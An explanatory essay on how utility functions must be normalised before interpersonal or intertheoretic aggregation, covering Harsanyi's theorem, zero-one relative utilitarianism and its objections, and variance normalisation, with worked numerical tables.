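# Normalising utility functions before adding them, and the probability distribution this requires

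## Why utilities need a common scale before they can be added

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person may face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Utilitarians, and many economists who study collective choice, want to add these numbers across people and pick the option with the highest total. But one person's numbers have no natural zero or unit, so the sum is meaningless until somebody decides how large one person's unit is relative to another's. A normalisation is a rule for setting these relative sizes for every utility function.

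Some normalisations use only the best and worst outcomes on each person's scale. Others use an average or a measure of spread, which depends on how probable each outcome is. This is awkward because the planner (whoever adds the utilities and chooses the option with the highest sum) also affects these probabilities.

### From lotteries to numbers

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published what is now the standard way to construct a utility function. It starts from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the construction with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. To find the utility of a strawberry, we can offer this person a choice between a strawberry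 for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. The person takes the gamble if *s* is close to 1 and the strawberry if *s* is close to 0. At exactly one value of *s* the person is indifferent, and that value is the utility of a strawberry on a scale where a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1.

Suppose this procedure gives the strawberry a utility of 0.9 and an apple a utility of 0.5. To find the utility of a coin toss between the two, we can replace each fruit with the gamble between a banana and a coconut that the person considers equally good. The strawberry becomes a 90% chance of a banana, and the apple becomes a 50% chance. The coin toss then gives a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 and a coconut otherwise, so its utility is 0.7. This is also its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible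 outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Apart from the laws of probability, the argument relies only on the person's willingness to swap things that are equally good.

That willingness follows from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). If they prefer A to B, they still prefer A after the same chance of C is mixed into both (independence). And if they rank B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse (continuity). Real people sometimes break these axioms, so the construction applies to them only as an idealisation.

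Bananas and coconuts were an arbitrary choice of endpoints. If the scale had given a banana 50 and a coconut 10, every other fruit would have moved by the same formula:

new utility = (50 − 10) × old utility + 10

The strawberry would then have a utility of 46 and the apple 30. This change is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by a positive number and then adds a constant. It leaves the person's preferences over lotteries unchanged, and the utility of each lottery is still the expected utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that no other kind of change preserves both. Preferences therefore determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function only up to a positive affine transformation.

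The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same under all these changes. The gap between strawberry and apple is 0.4 of the gap between banana and coconut on both the first scale (0.4 out of 1) and the second (16 out of 40). Such ratios are meaningful for one person, but they don't let us compare one person's differences with another's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

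### Shifting and stretching

The two operations in an affine transformation matter very differently once a planner starts to add. Take two people and three options, with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum after adding 100 to person 1's numbers | 101 | 101 | 100.5 |
| Sum after doubling person 1's numbers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

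On the original numbers A and B tie. Adding 100 to person 1's utilities raises every total by 100, so the tie remains. This is general: a constant added to one person's function appears in the total of every option and cancels in any comparison between them. (It cancels only while the same people exist whichever option the planner takes. If options differ in how many people they bring into existence, the zero matters too.)

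Doubling person 1's numbers breaks the tie, and A wins. But the doubled function represents the same preferences, so person 1 would still make the same choices between lotteries. More generally, if person 1's utilities are multiplied by a positive number *k*, the totals become *k* for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A wins if *k* is above 1, and B wins if it is below 1. The planner's choice between A and B therefore depends entirely on *k*, which the two people's preferences do not determine.

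Option B beats C at every positive value of *k*, because person 2 prefers B and person 1 is indifferent between them. Only the ratio of the two units can affect how the options rank, since doubling both functions doubles every total and preserves their ranking. A normalisation therefore has to fix one ratio for two people and *n* − 1 ratios for *n* people.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

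Why add at all? The economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), gave the answer on which most of the later literature builds. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people, a set of outcomes, and all the lotteries over those outcomes. The probabilities belong to the description of each lottery, so nobody disagrees about them. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with three conditions:

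1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so does the group's ranking.
2. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group's ranking agrees, and if in addition somebody strictly prefers it, the group's ranking is strict too. This is a strong form of the Pareto condition.
3. For each person there is a pair of lotteries between which that person is not indifferent while everybody else is. The name for this is independent prospects.

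Choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern functions *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ for the people and *v*₀ for the group. Then there are unique positive numbers *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, the social weights, and a unique constant *c*, such that for every lottery *p*

*v*₀(*p*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*p*) + *c*

The group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's original condition was weaker than the second one above. As Mongin (1994) restates it, the group must be indifferent between two prospects only when everyone in it is. This guarantees a weighted sum but not positive weights. Harsanyi remarked in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. Without independent prospects, the formula still holds, but more than one set of weights may satisfy it.

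The two-person example meets the third condition. Person 1 is indifferent between B and C, while person 2 is not. Person 2 is indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B, because both give an expected utility of 0.5. Person 1 prefers the toss, which gives an expected utility of 0.5, to C, which gives 0.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics and shows where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. The moral scale is set at 1 when both have a banana and at 0 when both have a coconut, and *x* is the moral utility of an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Bob. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.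 Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The first has expected moral utility *x*/2. The second has half the moral utility of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half that of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". So *x* is the sum of those two moral utilities.

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the moral ranking must match Ann's. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore has moral utility *aw*, where *a* is Ann's own utility for an apple and *w* is the moral utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has moral utility *sv*, where *s* is Bob's own utility for a strawberry and *v* is the moral utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. Adding the two parts gives *x* = *aw* + *sv*. The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any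 fruit for Bob, which Harsanyi did not spell out until 1992.

The weight *w* measures how highly the group ranks Ann having her best outcome and Bob his worst, on a scale from both having their worst to both having their best. Neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's can determine *w*, so it has to come from the group's ranking, which the theorem takes as given.

The same holds for A, B and C. A planner who is indifferent between A and B weights the numbers in the table equally. Another planner is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of C. That planner uses weights of 2 and 1, since 1 = ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.5. Both planners satisfy every condition of the theorem, but only the second ranks A above B.

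The weights also have no fixed value for a single planner. If someone rewrites person 1's utilities as 2, 0, 0, the first planner's weights change from 1 and 1 to ½ and 1, but the ranking of options does not change. Karni and Weymark argue more generally that the weights depend on which representations of the individual utility functions one uses, and that justifying particular representations takes further argument. One can even absorb the weights into the units, which turns the weighted sum into a plain one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem in this unweighted form and adds that it then holds only for a suitable choice of utility functions. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units, and once the weights are equal, all the moral content lies in the choice of units.

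Harsanyi's critics and defenders have long argued over whether his theorem supports utilitarianism, but there is little dispute that it establishes at most a weighted version of the doctrine. Greaves, who defends him against the main objection, concedes this.

Some people reject the premises. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond, who questioned in 1967 whether a group's ranking should obey the axioms of expected utility at all. In the example, a coin toss between A and B gives each person an even chance of the best outcome, which looks fairer than A for certain, yet on the original numbers the sum is the same for both. Anyone who accepts Diamond's objection has a reason not to add utilities, whatever the scale. The problem of the common scale arises for those who accept the premises and want to add.

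### What a utility function rates

An outcome may be a final state, such as who ends up owning what, or a whole history of the world. Two histories with the same ending can differ in utility because of what happened earlier. Greaves requires only that outcomes be specific enough to settle everything that matters to anyone's well-being, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to both kinds of outcome.

Experiences are a harder case. Suppose, and this is a substantial assumption, that utility belongs primarily to momentary experiences and that the utility of a history for a person is the sum over its moments. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method from health economics that relies on this assumption, in which a state has value 1/*n* if *n* years in it are as good as one year in some reference state. They note that the assumption rules out diminishing returns to a longer life. Under this assumption,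 we must also choose whether to scale utilities before or after summing over moments.

Suppose history A lasts one moment, B ten and C five. In A, person 1 has the best possible experience and person 2 the worst. In B and C, this is reversed at every moment. If the planner scales each person's experiences from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best and then adds them over time, person 1's totals for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 10 and 5. The sums across both people are 1, 10 and 5, so B wins and even C beats A. If the planner instead adds over time first and then scales each person's totals for whole histories from 0 to 1, person 1's totals stay the same and person 2's shrink to 0, 1 and 0.5. These are the numbers of the original example, and A ties with B again.

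Both procedures give everyone a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner scales experiences, one moment of person 1's best experience counts as much as one moment of person 2's best, and a person with a longer history can have more such moments. If the planner scales whole histories, person 1's single good moment counts as much as person 2's ten. Which scaling is fair is a moral question, and the planner does not face it until they specify whether the outcomes are experiences or whole histories.

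Shifts are no longer harmless here either, because a constant added to every moment adds more to a long history than to a short one. If person 1's experiences are rated from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the totals for A, B and C become 0, −10 and −5. Person 2's unshifted totals are 0, 10 and 5, so all three options tie at zero. The shift also changes person 1's own ranking, since B and C were equally bad before and B is now worse. When a planner sums experiences over histories of different lengths, zero therefore needs a definite meaning, such as an experience that makes a life neither better nor worse.

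### One agent and several moral theories

The same kind of sum arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is true and may want to weigh the theories against one another. A common proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, where the choice-worthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. An option's expected choice-worthiness is the sum of its choice-worthiness on each theory multiplied by the person's credence in that theory (the degree to which they believe it). Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call the problem of comparing choice-worthiness across theories "formally analogous" to that of comparing utilities across people.

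Their example concerns two views about population. Average utilitarians want the highest average well-being, and total utilitarians want the highest total. Suppose a policy halves average well-being and quadruples the number of people. Total well-being doubles, so refusing the policy is wrong on the total view, while accepting it is wrong on the average view. An agent who gives credence to both views needs to know which wrong would be greater. That requires an exchange rate between the two theories, and it is not obvious where one could come from.

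An agent's credences in different theories can guide its choices only once the theories' units are fixed. Suppose the two rows of the table represent two theories, and an agent with credence ½ in each finds A and B tied. Doubling the first theory's unit makes the agent prefer A, but so does keeping the old unit and raising the agent's credence in the first theory to ⅔. The agent would choose the same options in either case, so its choices can't reveal which change was made.

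Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Gustafsson with Olle Torpman among those who think choice-worthiness can never be compared across moral theories, and John Broome as someone who thinks it almost never can. Such sceptics have treated the difficulty as a strong reason to give up expected choice-worthiness. A reply that works for theories may also work for people, and vice versa, but the parallel is limited because a person's preferences over lotteries determine the ratios between differences in utility, whereas Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have to assume that such ratios exist for moral theories. An agent may well have some credence in a theory that only ranks options.

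### Lists and probabilities

Their own solution belongs to a family they call statistical normalisation. Each method in this family scales every utility function so that a chosen statistical property, such as the range, mean or variance, is the same for all of them.

Finding the range of a person's utilities requires only a list of the outcomes. In the example, person 1's utilities run from 0 to 1 whether A is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The mean also depends on how likely each outcome is. Person 1's mean utility is one third if A, B and C are equally likely, but 0.8 if A has a probability of 0.8. Any scale that uses the mean, or the spread around it, will therefore give person 1 a different unit in the two cases, which can change which option wins. But the probability of A depends partly on whether the planner will choose it.

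Choosing a common scale means deciding whether it should depend only on which outcomes are possible or also on how probable each one is. The first kind of scale requires only a list of outcomes, while the second also requires a probability for each outcome, which somebody has to supply before the planner chooses.

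## Giving everyone the same range from worst to best

The best-known scale that requires only a list of outcomes gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Suppose *u* is any utility function that represents someone's preferences, and min and max are its lowest and highest values on the list. The scaled utility of an outcome *x* is then

(*u*(*x*) − min) / (max − min)

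This is zero-one normalisation, and relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of the scaled utilities. Subtracting the minimum removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing by the range removes the arbitrary unit. In the fruit example, where a coconut had a utility of 10, a strawberry 46 and a banana 50, the strawberry's scaled utility is (46 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.9, the same as on the original scale. Two planners who start from different utility functions for the same people will therefore get the same totals. The formula fails only for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes, since their range is zero, but they have no preferences that could affect the ranking.

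### What a scaled difference measures

Karni and Weymark explain scaled utilities in terms of choices. A person's scaled utility for a lottery *p*, written Φ(*p*), is the probability of the best outcome in the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person finds exactly as good as *p*. They define the strength of the person's preference for *p* over *q* as Φ(*p*) − Φ(*q*), which is how much probability of the best outcome the person would give up to have *p* instead of *q*. In the fruit example, getting a strawberry instead of an apple is worth as much as raising the chance of a banana from 50% to 90%, so the preference has strength 0.4.

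Under relative utilitarianism, a percentage point of this probability counts the same for everyone. If one policy shifts ten percentage points of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best, and another does the same for Bob, the planner is indifferent between them. A person with enormously strong feelings, whom philosophers call a "utility monster", can't dominate the sum because their scale also stops at 1.

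Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that people who adopt such a scale may be claiming different things. They may believe that the gap between best and worst is the same size for everyone. They may deny this but think fairness requires a planner to treat the gaps as equal. Or they may think there is no fact about how the gaps compare, and want an equitable way to reach agreement anyway. The first claim is hard to believe, and Karni and Weymark themselves call it implausible that an objective measure of well-being, if one exists, would match the zero-one scale for every person. The strongest case for relative utilitarianism therefore rests on fairness.

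### From impartiality to equal weights

Karni and Weymark's proof starts from Harsanyi's conditions, which guarantee that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. Writing every person's utility on the zero-one scale fixes these weights up to a common factor, but they may still differ from person to person.

The new axiom, impartiality, applies when one person prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, another prefers *q* to *p*, and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent between *p* and *q*.

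In the earlier example with options A, B and C, person 1's utilities were 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's were 0, 1 and 0.5. These are already on the zero-one scale. Person 1 prefers A to B with strength 1, and person 2 prefers B to A with strength 1, so the group must be indifferent between A and B. This requires the two weights to be equal.

In a larger group, other people may also care whether A or B happens, so the proof has to construct two lotteries that matter only to the two people in question. It can do this because the condition of independent prospects guarantees each person a pair of lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. Suppose the two lotteries in Ann's pair differ by 0.4 on her scale, and the two in Bob's pair differ by 0.2 on his.

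1. Replace Ann's better lottery with an even mixture of her better and her worse one. Her gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which matches Bob's, and everybody else is still indifferent.
2. Let *p* be a coin toss that gives Ann's improved lottery on heads and Bob's worse lottery on tails. Let *q* be a coin toss that gives Ann's worse lottery on heads and Bob's better lottery on tails.
3. Ann prefers *p* with strength 0.1, Bob prefers *q* with strength 0.1, and nobody else cares. By impartiality, the group is indifferent.
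4. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, this indifference means that 0.1 × Ann's weight = 0.1 × Bob's weight. Their weights are therefore equal.

The same construction works for any two people, so all the weights are equal and the planner can simply add the scaled utilities.

Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont claimed in 1998 that deriving equal weights requires considering how the group would rank the options if people had different preferences (if Ann and Bob swapped theirs, for example). Karni and Weymark's proof uses only people's actual preferences and a measure of how strong they are.

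The moral content comes from the choice of that measure. If a planner had counted Ann's preferences as twice as strong as Φ indicates, the same four steps would have given her twice Bob's weight. Impartiality produces a set of weights from any measure of strength, so the planner still needs a reason to choose this one. Karni and Weymark admit that their choice is a normative assumption, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

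They also offer three defences of the measure, all of which they call contentious. First, a difference in probability is a natural measure of how much someone prefers one thing to another, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested. Second, the measure is easy to compute, because the utilities of outcomes that are certain determine the utility of every lottery. Third, if Ann's and Bob's claims about *p* and *q* are equally strong, they remain equally strong when we replace *p* and *q* with two different mixtures of them. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's suggestion covered only comparisons within one person, and the last two defences hold for any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whatever its unit. The defences therefore support measuring strength by differences in expected utility, but they don't justify making everyone's range equal, which still depends on Robbins's ethical principle.

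### Other axioms that lead to the same sum

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of seemingly reasonable axioms. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, allows the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Relative utilitarianism violates it because the normalised gap between two options depends on how far apart a person's best and worst outcomes are. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's axioms, mainly by relaxing independence so that the group's ranking can respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They proved that, for preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker axioms.

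Dhillon and Mertens's version of independence concerns redundant options. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over other options that everybody considers exactly as good. The group could obtain the same combination of expected utilities without it, so it should not affect how much weight anyone gets. Dhillon and Mertens also need the group's ranking to be continuous, in a rather intricate sense. Börgers and Choo (2017) note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that without continuity, Dhillon and Mertens's other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others share that person's preferences.

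Uzi Segal keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the resources that society has to divide. The decisive axiom in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) is that people agree that all policies giving everything to one person are equally bad. This fixes the weights on people's utilities. Suppose that receiving nothing has a utility of 0 for everyone and that nobody cares what others receive. If Ann gets everything, the weighted sum is her weight times her highest possible utility. This must equal the sum when Bob gets everything, so each person's weight must be the inverse of their highest possible utility, which is the weight Segal derives. Someone who thinks it less bad to give everything to a person who would benefit enormously than to a person who would hardly benefit will reject the axiom.

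Börgers and Choo start from the choices of a planner who respects the Pareto condition. From these choices they infer how much of Bob's chance of his best outcome the planner would sacrifice to increase Ann's by one point. They then place three further conditions on this rate of exchange:

- *Separability.* The rate between Ann and Bob depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. It follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences, so a planner can't give someone extra weight because their preferences are unusual.
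- *Invariance.* Suppose everybody except Ann is indifferent between three options, and Ann ranks one of them between the other two. If she changes her mind only about where exactly the middle option lies, the rate stays the same.
- *Anonymity.* The rate does not depend on who holds which preferences.

We can turn any of Ann's possible utility functions into any other by moving one option at a time, while some other option stays at 1 and another at 0. Under invariance, none of these moves changes her weight, so her weight can't depend on her preferences at all. This rules out a paternalistic planner who gives people less weight for having bad taste. It also rules out any scale based on an average or on a measure of spread across the options, because moving the middle option changes both. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

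The theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. It also excludes cases where two people have identical preferences, and Börgers and Choo regard a natural extension to all possible preferences as an open problem. They present the result as describing what a planner's choices reveal, and take no position on how a planner should compare people.

Amrita Dhillon published an earlier axiomatisation in 1998, but its correctness is in doubt. It relies on an extended Pareto condition, under which a planner can combine the preferences of a subgroup and then treat the subgroup as a single person. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to one of the results she used. They report that the errors affect both the statement and the proof of her main theorem, and that they do not know whether either can be repaired. Karni and Weymark also treat the correctness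 of her axiomatisation as an open question, and their own proof does not use her result.

### A scale that needs no forecast

The main practical advantage of zero-one normalisation is that the planner can set the scale before estimating how likely any outcome is. To place Ann on the scale, the planner has to know which possible outcomes she likes best and least. Her utilities for the outcomes in between come from hypothetical gambles. The planner still needs real probabilities to compute the expected utility of an uncertain option.

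As a result, the planner's own choice cannot disturb the weights. Two planners who disagree about the future will also use the same scale, provided that they agree on what is possible. (Florian Brandl's axiomatisation of 2021 covers people whose beliefs differ.)

For the same reason, a one-in-a-trillion outcome affects the scale as much as a nearly certain one. Several of the objections below involve this.

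### Other scales that look equally fair

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen doubted that zero-one normalisation is especially fair, because other scales treat people just as symmetrically. His example gives each person's worst option 0 and makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked, about moral theories, why we should equalise the gap between minimum and maximum and not the gap between mean and maximum. Applied to the three options of the earlier example, with each option counted equally in the mean, these rules give the following totals:

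| Rule applied to both people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst 0, utilities add up to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Best option one unit above the mean | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The first rule produces a tie, Sen's favours A, and Sepielli's favours B. All three apply the same formula to both people, so we cannot choose between them by requiring symmetry between people.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that Sepielli's and Sen's rules fail a different test of symmetry. Two moral theories might value four options in mirror-image ways: the first gives three options a value of 1 and one a value of 0, while the second gives three a value of 0 and one a value of 1. Neither theory seems to deserve more influence. But the gap between mean and maximum is 0.25 for the first theory and 0.75 for the second, so Sepielli's rule stretches the first theory's values three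 times as much. Sen's rule has the opposite bias, while zero-one normalisation treats the two theories alike.

The zero-one scale also follows from a general account of influence, under one definition of distance. A theory that rates all options the same has no effect on a decision, so we can measure any other theory's influence by how far its values are from the nearest set of identical values. If distance means the largest discrepancy for any single option, the nearest set gives every option the value halfway between the best and the worst, and the distance is half the range. Giving all theories equal influence then means giving them equal ranges. Ordinary Euclidean distance leads to equal variance instead.

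Daniel Hausman went much further in 1995, arguing that the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare people's utilities if utility merely represents strength of preference. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this because they can construct several alternatives. Sen's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who defends equal ranges by symmetry alone. It is less effective against Karni and Weymark or Börgers and Choo, whose axioms exclude Sen's rule, although his supporters can ask why they should accept those axioms.

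### Sophie and the murderer at the door

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a zero-one rule for moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), under the name "principle of equity among moral theories". In any given situation, the most right of the possible actions should count as equally right on every theory, and the least right as equally right too. (If a theory rates all the actions the same, they all count as maximally right.)

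Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to equal ranges with the case of Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which value can range only from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

Suppose the range covers everything that Sophie might ever face, the lie would save four people, and each life counts as one unit. The utilitarian scale is then twenty billion units long, so the lie gains 4/20,000,000,000 of the range. The absolutist theory puts nearly all actions near one end of its scale or the other, so the lie loses almost the whole range. Weighted by Sophie's credences, the loss is about 0.01 and the gain about 0.0000000002. The loss is about fifty million times the gain, so she must tell the truth. She would still have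 to do so if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not find this credible, so they reject equal ranges. The problem arises because zero-one normalisation ignores everything between the extremes. A theory that sorts actions into two classes has its full range at stake in many ordinary decisions, while a theory whose extremes are rare and enormous has almost nothing at stake in them.

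Lockhart's own principle does not lead to this result, because it equalises ranges only over the actions available in the situation. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, lying gets 1 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the absolutist one, so its expected value is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth. The case therefore counts against equalising ranges over all conceivable decisions. Lockhart's scale avoids this problem by changing from one situation to the next, but that causes other problems.

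A defender could also accept the verdict, at least when the scales represent people's preferences. Suppose Bob has the preferences of Sophie's utilitarianism and Ann has those of the absolutist theory. Bob would give up only a two-in-ten-billion chance of his best outcome to save the family, while Ann would give up almost any chance of hers to prevent the lie. Ann's preference is therefore far stronger in Karni and Weymark's sense, and the sum reflects what the two of them would choose.

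The two sides disagree about whether people or theories should be equal at their extremes or across the decisions that actually come up. Equality across decisions seems closer to what most people mean by an equal say, and Sophie's case is a strong reason to prefer it. But it requires information about how common different options are, which zero-one normalisation does not need. Equal variance, the alternative that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose, requires this information.

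### Which outcomes count as possible

Karni and Weymark end with an objection to the rule they have just axiomatised. Suppose we add an outcome that is better for one person than any existing one, while everyone else's best and worst outcomes stay the same. Rescaling shrinks that person's other utilities, and the group's ranking of two old options may reverse, even though neither can lead to the new outcome.

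In the running example, A has a total of 1 and C a total of 0.5. Now a new outcome D becomes possible. For person 1, D is three times as far above the worst outcome as A is, and person 2 likes D no more than A. Person 1's utility for A falls to one third, and so does A's total. C's total is still 0.5, because it comes entirely from person 2. The group now prefers C to A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Person 1 has lost influence because an outcome they like much more became possible. A new worst outcome would have had a similar effect.

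Karni and Weymark call such a reversal "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" and compare it with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each candidate points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Adding a candidate under that rule can also change the order of the others.

Anyone who compares people using only their preferences must accept some dependence of this kind. According to the quotation that opens Dhillon and Mertens's abstract, we can learn that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's only from how both people compare those options with further ones. Börgers and Choo add that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people have expected-utility preferences over lotteries, as Sen proved in 1970. Relative utilitarianism does limit the dependence, because adding any number of outcomes between a person's best and worst does not change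 that person's scale.

This reply is a general defence of dependence on other outcomes, but the planner still has to decide which outcomes to list. If the planner included every conceivable outcome, nothing new could ever appear, but the extremes would be so remote that theories like Sophie's utilitarianism would have almost no influence on ordinary decisions. If the planner includes only what might realistically happen, the scale will change whenever circumstances do. The planner must also choose a probability below which an outcome no longer counts. That judgement is much cruder than a full forecast, but it gives full weight to an outcome just above the threshold and none to one just below it.

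### Utilities without a limit

The formula also assumes that a best and a worst outcome exist. Karni and Weymark guarantee this by allowing only finitely many outcomes. Range normalisation can also work with infinitely many outcomes. Edi Karni's earlier axiomatisation, from 1998, requires them and weights each person's utility by the inverse of its range. If a person's utilities are bounded but no outcome reaches the bound, we can use the limit they approach, but this doesn't work if the utilities are unbounded.

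Total utilitarianism is an obvious example if there is no largest possible population. Suppose we impose artificial limits, so that value runs from −10 billion to 10 billion lives. Saving four people is then worth two ten-billionths of the range. If both limits are a thousand times larger, it is worth a thousandth as much. As the limits grow, every finite difference shrinks towards zero as a share of the range, and a theory with a finite range will eventually outweigh total utilitarianism in any decision about a fixed number of lives. This is why Sophie's utilitarianism needed limits of ten billion lives for the comparison to make sense.

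A relative utilitarian can reply that a real planner has finite resources and will never face an unlimited range of outcomes. The formula then works again, but the weight it gives a theory depends on the limit the planner assumes. If one planner thinks humanity could at most fill the Earth and another thinks it could fill a galaxy, they will give total utilitarianism very different weights, even in a decision that affects only four people.

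## Giving everyone the same spread across the options

A scale that measures how much a person's utilities typically vary can do without a best and a worst outcome. Suppose half of a total utilitarian's options create one happy life, a quarter create two, an eighth create three, and so on without end. No number of lives is the largest, so the range is infinite. But the mean is 2 lives, and the average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance, is also 2. A planner can therefore set the scale by the variance. This works as long as extreme values are rare enough. (If the number of lives doubled at every step while the share of options halved, even the mean would be infinite.)

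Variance normalisation gives every utility function a variance of 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that it is the best of the scales that equalise some statistic. MacAskill had already devoted a chapter to it, under the name "variance voting", in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it again in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), for theories whose units have no true exchange rate. All three works are mainly about moral theories, but the formulas are the same for people. Utilities here are assigned to options, meaning the actions open to the decision-maker.

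### Five statistics and one example

A measure *q* gives every option *x* a weight *q*(*x*), and the weights add up to 1. Where the weights should come from is a hard question in its own right, and equal weights will do for now. Let *m* be the mean of a person's utilities, which is the sum of *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) over all options. Apart from the range, the statistics a planner could equalise are:

- *Variance*, the sum of *q*(*x*)(*u*(*x*) − *m*)² over all options. Its square root is the standard deviation.
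- *Mean absolute difference*, the sum of *q*(*x*)*q*(*y*)|*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)| over all pairs of options. This is the average gap between two options drawn at random.
- *Mean absolute deviation from the median*, the sum of *q*(*x*)|*u*(*x*) − *d*| over all options. The median *d* is a value with at most half the weight above it and at most half below.
- *Max-mean*, which is the highest utility minus *m*. Sepielli's rule equalises this.
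- *Mean-min*, which is *m* minus the lowest utility. Sen's rule comes to the same thing if everybody has the same number of options.

To normalise, the planner divides each person's utilities by the chosen statistic. If that statistic is the variance, the planner divides by its square root, the standard deviation, because variance is in squared units. Subtracting the mean first would turn the utilities into standard scores, but this shifts every option's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the options rank. As on the zero-one scale, people who are indifferent between all options need no scaling.

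In the example with options A, B and C, person 1's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Suppose each option has a weight of ⅓. Person 1's mean is ⅓, and the variance is ⅓ × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2/9. Person 2's mean is ½, and the variance is ⅓ × (¼ + ¼ + 0) = 1/6. The standard deviations are about 0.471 and 0.408. Dividing by them raises person 1's utility for A to 2.12 and person 2's utility for B to 2.45. The other statistics give these totals:

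| Statistic equalised | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.471 | 0.408 | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.444 | 0.444 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Deviation from the median | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Max-mean | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean-min | 0.333 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

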